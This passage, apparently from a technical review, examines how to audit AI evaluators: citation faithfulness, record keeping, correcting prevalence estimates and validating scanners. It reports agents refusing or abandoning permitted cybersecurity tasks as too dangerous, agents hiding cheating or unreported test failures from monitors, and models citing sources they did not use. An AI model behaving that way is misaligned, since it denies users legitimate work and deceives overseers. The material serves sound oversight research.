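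On three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, 9.1% to 14.8% of the model's citations moved to the altered passage, compared with 2.9% on a set based on web pages. The control, which left out the planted words, mattered most when the model had already cited the altered passage for another sentence. In those cases, the raw rate was 79% to 90%, but the control rate was 100%, so the raw rate reflected only how the researchers had picked the passages.

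Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers. None cited clearly more faithfully than the original model, though the study was large enough to detect a change of about 7 points. Rewarding correct answers evidently doesn't teach a model to cite more faithfully.

Khan and Bhuyan take a moved citation as a sign that the model cites a source it didn't use. The model did cite the cartoon without using it, but it may still have taken the answer from the Ledger article and then chosen the citation by matching words. The test shows that citations can follow surface wording, but not where the answers came from.

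#### Changed facts

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested more directly where a model's answer came from. They replaced a fact, such as a date, with a false one everywhere it appeared in the retrieved passages. A model that then gave the false date had used the passages, while one that gave the original had used its memory.

| Model | Answers from memory |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% |
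| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% |

The four largest models attached a citation to 89% to 100% of the answers they gave from memory, about as often as to their other answers.

The rates depend heavily on how the passages are edited. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 4.6% when the false date was 2 to 5 years off and 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years off, presumably because the larger errors were less plausible. An early version of the test left the original dates in the passages' titles, which roughly doubled the measured rates. The 14-billion-parameter model often detected the manipulation. In about a quarter of its cases, the answer contained the false date, the date the model had learned in training, and an objection to the source.

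An evaluator normally can't remember what happened in a private transcript, so these rates don't carry over to transcript analysis. But its verdict can still rest on something it doesn't cite, such as the agent's confident tone. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) looks for a similar fault in legal verdicts that name a real, accurate authority but don't depend on it. It changes the named authority and checks whether the verdict changes too.

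### How much evidence people consider enough

Deciding whether a passage supports a verdict also takes judgement, and people set different thresholds. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026) examines a classifier that predicts whether the European Court of Human Rights found a violation. Two automatic methods, MaRC and ISR, picked out the text behind its predictions in ten cases, and a legal expert chose passages from the same cases. A second expert read each of the 30 selections by itself and judged whether the passages supported a finding of violation and whether they were sufficient to conclude that there was one.

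MaRC's selections failed on both questions in seven of the ten cases, and ISR's failed on both in nine. Many were fragments such as "stated that, based" or parts of dates. Yet MaRC scored best on versions of the removal tests in which higher is always better, with 0.61 for sufficiency and 0.78 for comprehensiveness, compared with 0.25 and 0.45 for random selections. Its scores are high partly because it chooses text by optimising for these two properties. The study shows that text can influence a model without giving a person good reason to accept the model's prediction.

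The title refers to disagreement between experts and the methods. One expert judged ten cases in the main study, so it can't measure how much experts disagree with each other, but the preparation for it gives some indication. Four legal experts needed four rounds of pilot work on twelve decisions to settle what "support" meant. When annotators then judged individual passages from five other cases, their agreement was 0.73 for MaRC and 0.53 for ISR, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. They rejected more than 90% of those passages, so even this level of agreement came from material that was mostly easy to reject.

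Annotators sometimes disagree on simpler material too. Five annotators labeled a random 4% of FEVER claims, and their agreement on the labels was 0.68 on a similar scale. In ERASER's datasets, agreement about which words count as evidence ranged from 0.62 to 0.85.

#### Different evidence for the same verdict

Two people can also reach the same verdict from different evidence. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026) examined 84 false health claims, each of which cites a real study and misrepresents it. Expert reviewers had already explained what was wrong with each claim. Three models read the studies and judged the claims, and the researchers split the models' explanations for correct verdicts into separate arguments. They accepted an argument if it matched one from the expert reviewers, or if the study supported it and a panel of judge models rated it fully relevant and sufficient.

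| Model | Arguments | Matched the expert's | Accepted in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 158 | 19.0% | 81.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 127 | 10.2% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84 | 11.9% | 86.9% |

For one claim about hydroxychloroquine, the expert objected only to a hasty generalisation. The model's output included the same objection and a second one, that the claim left out relevant evidence. The researchers accepted the second objection as valid.

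The low match rates probably exaggerate the difference. A match required the same label from a list of nine fallacies, and even the models' labels agreed only moderately with each other. The acceptance rates may be too high, because the judge panel consisted of the same three models. Still, scoring an evaluator against one expert's citations would probably mark many good citations as wrong. The volunteers who rechecked FEVER similarly found 308 sets of evidence that the original annotators had not recorded for claims already labelled "supported" or "refuted".

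Correct verdicts may also have depended little on the studies. All three models rejected more of the claims when they judged them from memory, with a different prompt and no study to read. GPT-5 rejected 84.9% from memory and 74.6% with the full study, while Claude Opus 4.7 rejected 76.6% from memory and 44.6% with the full study. Every claim was false, so a model that rejected everything would have scored 100%, and these figures do not measure general accuracy.

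### Automated support checkers

People are too slow to check every citation, so many systems use a model to do it. A common choice is a natural language inference (NLI) model, a classifier that estimates whether one text implies another. Abbas and colleagues used one to try to identify answers that had come from memory. It did no better than chance on any of the six models, and neither did three other NLI models.

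Abbas and colleagues say the cause is structural, because a model that answers from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. This is a good explanation in ordinary use. If the model remembers a date that also appears in the cited passage, the passage does support the answer, and no support checker can detect that the model didn't use the passage.

In one experiment, researchers replaced the date in every passage. Qwen2.5-7B gave 35 answers from memory, and none of their dates appeared in the cited passage. Among the answers it took from the passages, 96.5% had a date that did appear there, so a plain text search would have separated the two groups almost perfectly. The NLI model, which was meant to check whether the passage supported the answer, gave the answers from memory a higher average score (0.329) than the answers from the passages (0.214). For numbers, dates and test results,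 a team should also run an exact comparison.

Checkers can also be too strict. Ghafoor and colleagues had GPT-5 write five questions about each part of an argument and answer them twice, once from the argument and once from the study. They provisionally marked a part as unsupported if the two answers differed. One of the researchers then checked each marked part against the study. After this check, the share of arguments that were new but backed by the study rose from 62.7% to 74.7% for GPT-5, from 49.6% to 81.1% for Qwen3-32B, and from 69.0% to 82.1% for Claude. (The paper's text gives these increases as 5 to 19 points, but its table shows 12 to 31.5.) Many of the questions had been too general, or had asked for a different level of detail than the study gave. The researcher reread only the rejected parts and knew which model had written them, so the corrected figures may be too high.

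Language models that judge support directly have not reliably matched an expert either. Namazov and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x7B and Gemma 2 27B the 30 legal documents and the expert's two questions. Without worked examples, the models' agreement with the expert ranged from −0.03 to 0.40 on sufficiency and from −0.23 to 0.29 on support, where 0 is chance. Llama did best on both, but with so few documents, the 95% confidence interval for its 0.40 runs from 0.05 to 0.71, so it could be a fairly good checker or a nearly useless one. All three models date from 2024 or earlier. Current ones may do better, but a team would have to test this on its own labelled citations.

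## What a reviewer can check from stored records

Suppose an outside reviewer receives only the bad record for the six-message transcript, a year after the evaluator wrote it. The reviewer can read the "no" and see that the explanation gives reasons for it. The reviewer needs the transcript to check that M5 and M6 exist or to notice the failed test in M3, and needs the evaluator's prompt to check whether it included M3.

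Auditability here means what a third party can establish from the stored material alone, without asking the team that ran the evaluator or rerunning it. It depends heavily on what the team kept besides the verdict, explanation and citations.

### What to keep

| Stored item | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| The input exactly as the evaluator received it, with message identifiers | What did the evaluator judge, and which messages were missing? |
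| The full text of the prompt and the rubric, with version numbers | What question does the verdict answer? |
| The exact model identifier and settings, including temperature, thinking, length limit and schema | What produced the verdict? |
| The raw response | Does the stored verdict match what the evaluator wrote? |
| The parse status | Is this a verdict, or a default that a program filled in after a parse failure? |
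| Every retry, with its response and error message | Did the evaluator answer differently the first time? |

A link to the agent's log is not enough for the first item, because the pipeline may have removed system messages or split the log before the evaluator read it. The record also needs the rubric's text, because definitions change during a project, as Dubois and colleagues' definition of an indirect refusal did. A reader can use a hash like the one in RULERS to confirm that a text is the right version, but only if somebody kept the text.

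Teams often overlook retries. Suppose the schema allows "yes" and "no", and the evaluator first answers "unclear". The software rejects the reply and asks again, and the evaluator answers "no". If the team stores only the last attempt, the record looks like any other "no", and a reviewer can't see that the evaluator first answered "unclear".

Some figures describe the whole run rather than a single record. In *DEMM-Bench*, Solozobov (2026) requires anyone who adds a language-model judge to the benchmark to report the model family, prompt version, how much repeated judgements vary, the share of malformed outputs, and how often the judge disagrees or abstains.

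### Why a rerun may not settle a dispute

An auditor who doubts a hosted model's verdict often can't send the same prompt to the same model and compare the results. The provider may have retired the model or changed it without changing its name, and the customer may not control some settings. For *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar (2026) ran frontier models through vendors' interfaces without control over the temperature. Even when nothing has visibly changed, the same judge can return a different verdict, as Ayyagari's repeated runs showed.

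A rerun is a new measurement, so neither a matching answer nor a different one proves whether the stored record is correct. Solozobov describes a related problem in software that rebuilds its state by replaying a log of events, where even a perfectly preserved log can lead to different outputs if the model or the prompt has changed since.

The parser, by contrast, is ordinary software, so an auditor can repeat the step from text to verdict exactly if the team kept the raw response and the parser's code. This would expose the errors described earlier, such as a "Yes" in bold that a program stored as False.

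### Fields that exist and fields that answer

An archive can have every field in the table above and still lack information an auditor needs. For example, a record with "rubric_version: v3" satisfies a schema that requires a rubric version, but if nobody kept the text of v3, the auditor can't tell how the rubric defined a refusal.

Solozobov built DEMM-Bench to measure this gap in the logs of AI agents. It has 64 synthetic cases, made by combining eight kinds of logging system with eight conditions. In one condition the log is complete. In the others, a program removes or corrupts something, for example by deleting the record of which policy applied or making two fields disagree about who acted. A log counts as sufficient only if it answers everything the case requires about matters such as the actor, the authority behind the action, the policy, and the versions of the model and prompt. Only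 the eight complete logs pass. Solozobov then ran five simple checks:

| Check | Logs it called sufficient | Of those, insufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a trace of the decision? | 56 | 48 |
| Does the record follow a schema? | 56 | 48 |
| Is there a ledger entry? | 40 | 32 |
| Are four standard kinds of document all present? | 8 | 0 |
| Does the log pass the validator for its own format? | 8 | 0 |

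The first three checks did not detect any of the missing policy records, because the trace, the schema and the ledger entry were still there in every case.

These figures are weak evidence of how often real logs fall short, because one person designed the cases, fixed rules set the labels, and 56 of the 64 logs are insufficient by construction. A check that looks only for a container will obviously pass a log when a program has deleted the contents and left the container. The benchmark results also give mixed support for the remedy of examining each property separately. Solozobov's own scorer, which does this, never wrongly marked a log as sufficient, but neither did the last two checks in the table, and the scorer classified only 56% of the individual properties correctly.

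The distinction still helps anyone designing an audit. The auditor can pick twenty verdicts at random and try to answer each question in the first table using only the archive, rather than counting filled fields.

### How many flags are right

A perfect archive still doesn't show whether the verdicts are correct. That takes a validation set of items with trusted labels.

Suppose a scanner reads 1,000 transcripts and flags 80 for cheating. On the validation set, it flagged 90% of the transcripts that contained cheating (its sensitivity) and correctly passed 95% of those that didn't (its specificity). Let θ be the true share of transcripts with cheating. The flags come from two sources, real cases that the scanner caught and innocent transcripts that it flagged by mistake:

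0.08 = 0.90 × θ + (1 − 0.95) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives:

θ = (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.85 ≈ 0.035

About 35 of the 1,000 transcripts contain cheating, less than half the number flagged.

| | Cheating | No cheating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 32 | 48 | 80 |
| Not flagged | 3 | 917 | 920 |
| Total | 35 | 965 | 1,000 |

Only 32 of the 80 flags (40%) are correct, even though all 80 records may parse, cite real messages and contain a sensible explanation. The scanner wrongly flags only 5% of innocent transcripts, but there are so many of them that the false flags outnumber the correct ones.

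This correction is called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after Rogan and Gladen's 1978 paper. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) both apply it to language-model judges, estimating sensitivity and specificity from human-labelled items.

#### How far to trust the correction

The accuracy of the estimate depends on the sensitivity and specificity used to calculate it, and for rare behaviour the specificity matters most. If the scanner's true specificity were 94% instead of 95%, the corrected share would fall from 3.5% to 2.4%. At 92%, it would be zero, because false alarms would account for all 80 flags.

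A small validation set can't distinguish these cases. If the 95% came from 100 innocent transcripts, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 89% to 98%. The true share of cheating could then be anything from zero to almost 7%, even if the other figures were exact.

A poor judge makes the correction less reliable. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the correction becomes unstable when its denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, is small. The denominator is zero for a judge that flags guilty and innocent transcripts equally often. An error of one percentage point in the flag rate moves the estimate by 1.2 points when the denominator is 0.85 and by 10 points when it is 0.10.

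*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows how to carry this uncertainty into a published result. The researchers used GPT-5.4 to classify 65,704 pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers as similar or not. They first tested it on 164 labelled pairs, and it classified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 others correctly. To get a confidence interval, they repeated the correction 10,000 times, each time drawing a new sample of the 82 papers and new values for the sensitivity and specificity. The spread of those values reflected the uncertainty of estimating them from only 70 and 94 pairs. The researchers took the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

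They also state the assumption that the judge's error rates are the same across all the pairs, which resampling can't test. The same problem arises when a team validates a scanner on one agent's transcripts and uses it on another's. If the second agent hides its cheating better, the scanner's sensitivity drops, but the correction still uses the higher value measured on the first agent.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* also covers an alternative called PPI++, which starts from the human labels:

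estimate = share in the human-labelled set + λ × (judge's flag rate on the other items − judge's flag rate on the labelled set)

The factor λ is chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. Suppose people find cheating in 4% of a random sample, the judge flags 9% of that sample and 8% of the rest, and λ is 0.5. The estimate is 4% + 0.5 × (8% − 9%), or 3.5%. This method requires human labels for each new agent, but the judge's error rate can vary between agents.

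### The transcripts that nobody flagged

Teams usually review what a scanner flags, because a flag gives them something to look at. In the example, reviewing all 80 flags would reveal the 48 false alarms but none of the missed cases.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) reports on a judge that monitored AI agents handling transactions and caught only about a fifth of the kinds of defect present. In one part of the study, it flagged nothing. The Rogan–Gladen formula can't correct such a result. With perfect specificity, it divides the flag rate of zero by the sensitivity and returns zero, however low the sensitivity is.

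When a judge with low sensitivity flags some cases, the true rate may be several times the flag rate. At a sensitivity of 0.2 and perfect specificity, a flag rate of 10% corresponds to a true rate of 50%. *Catching One in Five* treats such multiples as rough illustrations because it measured the share of defect patterns the judge caught, while this calculation requires the share of individual defective cases caught.

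The remedy is to read a fairly large random sample of the unflagged transcripts. If someone reads 100 of the 920 and finds no cheating, there could easily still be about 26 cases among the 920, since a sample of 100 would miss all of them about 5% of the time. With 32 correct flags and 26 missed cases, the scanner's sensitivity would be 55%, far below the supposed 90%.

### Validating a refusal scanner

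Dubois and colleagues describe how to validate a scanner as part of a seven-step procedure for analysing logs. They start from a question, organise the logs and read some of them before building anything. In their worked example, models did unexpectedly badly on cybersecurity tasks, and reading a few transcripts showed that some agents had called key steps too dangerous or stopped halfway.

A keyword search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found some refusals, but it was unreliable because models refused in so many different ways. The team built a language-model scanner with four labels: no refusal, partial refusal (the agent objects but makes real progress), indirect refusal (it avoids the task without saying so) and critical refusal (it never attempts the task). The validation has four steps.

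1. Run the scanner.
2. Choose a sample that covers passed and failed tasks, uncertain verdicts and every label. If the scanner reports only what it finds, include transcripts where it found nothing.
3. Get trusted labels. One careful person may be enough for an objective question such as whether a tool call succeeded. A subjective one needs several people, because they will disagree. Ideally, none of them should know the scanner's verdicts or the result that the researchers expect.
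4. Compare the scanner's verdicts with these labels.

The arithmetic in the second step has to account for reading only a sample of the unflagged transcripts. Suppose a team reviews all 80 flags in the earlier example and finds 32 correct, then reads 100 of the 920 unflagged transcripts and finds one case of cheating. Each transcript in that sample represents 9.2 unflagged transcripts, so the one missed case represents about nine. The estimated sensitivity is therefore 32/(32 + 9.2), or 78%. Without this weighting, it would be 32/33, or 97%.

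A single researcher labelled 400 samples for the refusal scanner, on the grounds that refusal is fairly objective. The scanner got 99.0% of the four-way labels right. Its F1 score for refusal against no refusal was 0.998. F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of real cases found, and a perfect score is 1.

The scores are excellent, but the paper names GPT-5 as the scanner model and then attributes them to Sonnet 4, so it's unclear which model they describe. A stored model identifier would show which one was used. F1 also leaves out the transcripts that the scanner correctly passed, so a reader can't use it to calculate specificity or to correct a refusal rate for the scanner's errors. Publishing the counts of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives would make both possible.

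The team tested its widened definition of an indirect refusal on the same validation set that had prompted the change. This is a sensible way to improve a scanner, but because the set helped shape the rubric, it can no longer be used to test the rubric independently. A final check needs transcripts that nobody used for tuning, labelled under the final definition.

A record from the printed scanner can also match the schema and still contain a bad label. The schema has a true/false field for refusal and a text field for the type of refusal. The four permitted types are listed only in the text field's description, so the schema accepts any string there. It also accepts "false" combined with a critical refusal. Restricting the text field to the four types and having a program derive the true/false value from it would prevent both errors.

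The text being judged can influence the evaluator. For example, this scanner sometimes continued the agent's task instead of grading it. A subtler influence could change the verdict and still produce a valid record.

Because models respond differently to the same rubric, Dubois and colleagues advise repeating the whole validation whenever the scanner's model changes.

### How well evaluators check single criteria

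Refusals are easier to recognise than much of what people ask evaluators to check. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested harder cases with a benchmark called RuVerBench. Each of its 2,458 items pairs an AI system's output with a single criterion and includes a human label for whether the output meets that criterion. The outputs are research reports in 1,615 items, averaging 7,100 tokens, and transcripts of coding agents in the other 843, averaging 49,400 tokens. Two groups labelled every item independently and agreed on 90.4% of them, then reviewed the rest against the evidence.

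The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of met criteria that the judge labels "met" and the share of unmet criteria that it labels "unmet". A judge that always answers "met" scores 50%, however many criteria the outputs meet.

| | Research reports | Coding transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Best judge | 94.7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) | 89.4% (GPT-5.4) |
| Human reference | 94.5% | 90.5% |
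| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.6% | 72.3% |

The best judges were about as accurate as the people, but that may not be accurate enough for rare failures. If a judge correctly classifies 89.4% of met criteria and 89.4% of unmet criteria, and agents break a certain rule in 5% of transcripts, only about 31% of the judge's reports of a broken rule will be correct.

Ordinary rubrics may also be harder than this benchmark, because Peng and colleagues removed criteria that were subjective, combined several conditions or couldn't be settled from the available evidence.

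In one example from Peng and colleagues, the judge's explanation is true but its verdict is wrong. A user asks an agent to paste a secret key, and the agent refuses, citing a hidden internal rule. The criterion is that the agent must not reveal its hidden instructions. The judge marks the criterion as met and explains that the agent refused to reveal secrets. The agent did refuse, but it revealed a hidden instruction by citing the rule. The two main kinds of error Peng and colleagues found were accepting partial evidence as if it met the whole criterion and adding requirements that the criterion doesn't contain.

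#### Batching, voting and prompts

RuVerBench tested several common ways of running judges, using six models and a fifth of the benchmark. Putting several criteria into one call saves money because the judge reads the transcript only once. This changed accuracy little for research reports, but for coding transcripts every model's accuracy fell once a call contained four or five criteria, often by more than 10 points. Zhang and colleagues' small judges also lost accuracy when they assessed a whole rubric at once, but RuVerBench suggests that the loss depends heavily on the material.

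Taking a majority vote over repeated runs helped, more so for coding transcripts, and most of the gain came from the first three to five votes. Voting can't correct an error that the judge makes every time.

A vote between different models might correct more errors. The errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of only 16.1% for research reports and 20.6% for coding. On coding transcripts, GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps. But the errors aren't independent. If overlap means shared errors as a proportion of all errors, independent errors at this level of accuracy would overlap by only about 4% for research reports and 7% for coding. When two such judges agree, the verdict deserves more confidence, but less than it would if their errors were independent.

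The wording of the prompt can affect accuracy as much as the choice of model. A stricter prompt raised Qwen3.5-27B's score on coding transcripts by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. An archive that records the model but not the prompt therefore omits a major influence on accuracy.

### Asking a second model to check the explanations

Because validation takes so much human work, a team might have a second model judge whether each explanation is correct. Arunkumar tested something close to this on cases where software can compute the right answer. In the test, 20 language models explained cases in which a fixed set of rules had denied a request, such as an application for public housing.

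In one case, a family has assets above the limit and also owns a suitable home. Either fact alone bars it from public housing. Gemma-4-12B's explanation is true and cites the right regulation, but it mentions only the assets. If the family reduces its assets and applies again, it will still be turned down because of the home. Arunkumar counts an explanation as good if changing the facts it cites could reverse the decision. Of 17,859 explanations that fully covered at least one real reason, 37% failed this test.

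Three judge models each read 2,800 explanations along with the case. They gave one rating from 1 to 5 for whether the reasons were true and another for whether changing exactly the facts named would get the request approved.

| Judge | Rated 4 or 5 for correctness | AUROC, correctness | AUROC, outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 84% | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87% | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89% | 0.56 | 0.67 |

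Here, AUROC, used earlier for confidence scores, is the chance that a good explanation gets a higher rating than a bad one, with ties counting as half. Suppose a judge gives a 5 to 90% of the good explanations and 80% of the bad ones, and a 3 to the rest. If we pair each good explanation with each bad one, the good one gets the higher rating in 0.90 × 0.20, or 18%, of pairs, and the two tie in 0.90 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.20, or 74%. The AUROC is 0.18 + 0.74/2, or 0.55, which is barely better than chance, and it can't be much higher for any judge that gives nearly every explanation a 5.

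The judges were partly answering a different question, which was whether the explanation was correct. The reason about the family's assets is true, so a high correctness rating is fair. But the ratings were also a poor measure of correctness, with an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.56 for separating explanations that named a real reason for the denial from those that didn't.

Asking about the outcome worked far better for two of the judges, but the third reached only 0.67. Arunkumar could discover this only because software had computed the right answers, so a team that uses a second model as a checker has to validate that model as well.

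The order of the questions also affected the AUROC. On a set of 700 explanations, it was 0.94 when GPT-6 Luna rated an explanation's overall quality right after the outcome question, and 0.89 when the model rated quality in a separate call.

If a second model is asked "Is this explanation correct?" about the bad record in the six-message example, it is likely to answer yes, since M5 does show 11 passed and no failures. A better question is "Did any test fail that the agent neither fixed nor reported?" To answer that, the model has to read the transcript as well as the explanation, which takes about as much compute as the first evaluation.

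### What explanations do to human reviewers

People who review records also risk approving whatever sounds right. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at Google DeepMind in which people checked the factual accuracy of sentences that Gemini had written in reply to users. Of 1,918 sentences, an AI fact-checker judged 87.7% correctly, and a majority vote of the human raters, working without help, judged 80.6% correctly.

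The researchers ran the AI fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 0.62 or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and people were right 71.3% of the time. Having people check just those sentences and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The team then tried ten ways of helping the raters with the difficult sentences. Raters relied too much on the AI when they saw its reasoning, verdict or confidence. When they saw only the search results and selected quotations, they did better where the AI was right and no worse where it was wrong. Overall accuracy rose to 91.3%, which implies that the raters got about 85% of the 280 sentences right. This suggests that a review tool should show the cited passages first and hide the verdict and explanation until the reviewer has formed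 a view.

As the raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and the forms of help that pointed to an answer made them worse at rating. A review process that works in its first month may therefore need retesting later.

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) studied which information people use when they can see both an AI system's verdict and the evidence. Its 208 participants each saw eight claims with the AI's verdict, its stated certainty and, for some participants, a written explanation. They could open two evidence documents in the same window, and had to choose between using the AI's verdict and asking for more research. Most named the evidence as the most useful information, whether or not the AI was right. Participants who saw an explanation used the evidence less, but went back to it when the explanation seemed weak. Those who reported more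 trust in the system tended to use the explanations more, while those who reported less trust relied more on the evidence.

People probably check sources more often when they are easy to open. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the sources were links to other websites, and participants clicked at least one only 22% to 28% of the time. A reviewer is more likely to check a cited message if clicking its number opens it beside the record than if they have to look it up. But participants in Warren and colleagues' study could open everything the AI had used, while the messages cited from a transcript are only part of what the evaluator read.

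Explanations may also do little for reviewers who can judge the answer themselves. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) asked 19 undergraduates whether a model's answers to competition maths problems were right. The students were correct 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's justification. That difference is about four ratings out of 152, so it isn't evidence that justifications do harm, but there is no sign of a benefit either. Seeing the justification helped language models acting as raters much more, raising their accuracy from 55.0% to 84.8% when they had no room to reason.

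More worryingly, Zhu and colleagues found that model raters who saw an answer with its justification tended to be worse at telling right from wrong when the answers came from more accurate models. Their measure gave equal weight to right and wrong answers and to easy and hard cases. For one 8-billion-parameter model on school maths, they looked at wrong answers that the raters had accepted when they saw the answer alone. With the justification, the raters caught 71.7% of these errors at an early stage of the model's training, but only 60.2% after it had also been trained on preferences between answers. Zhu and colleagues suggest that such training makes all the model's text more fluent, including the justifications for its mistakes.

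This is a further reason to keep the people who label a validation set from seeing the evaluator's output. If they read a fluent explanation before deciding, some will accept the evaluator's mistakes and record them as trusted labels. The evaluator will then appear more accurate than it is, and the prevalence correction will use that inflated accuracy.
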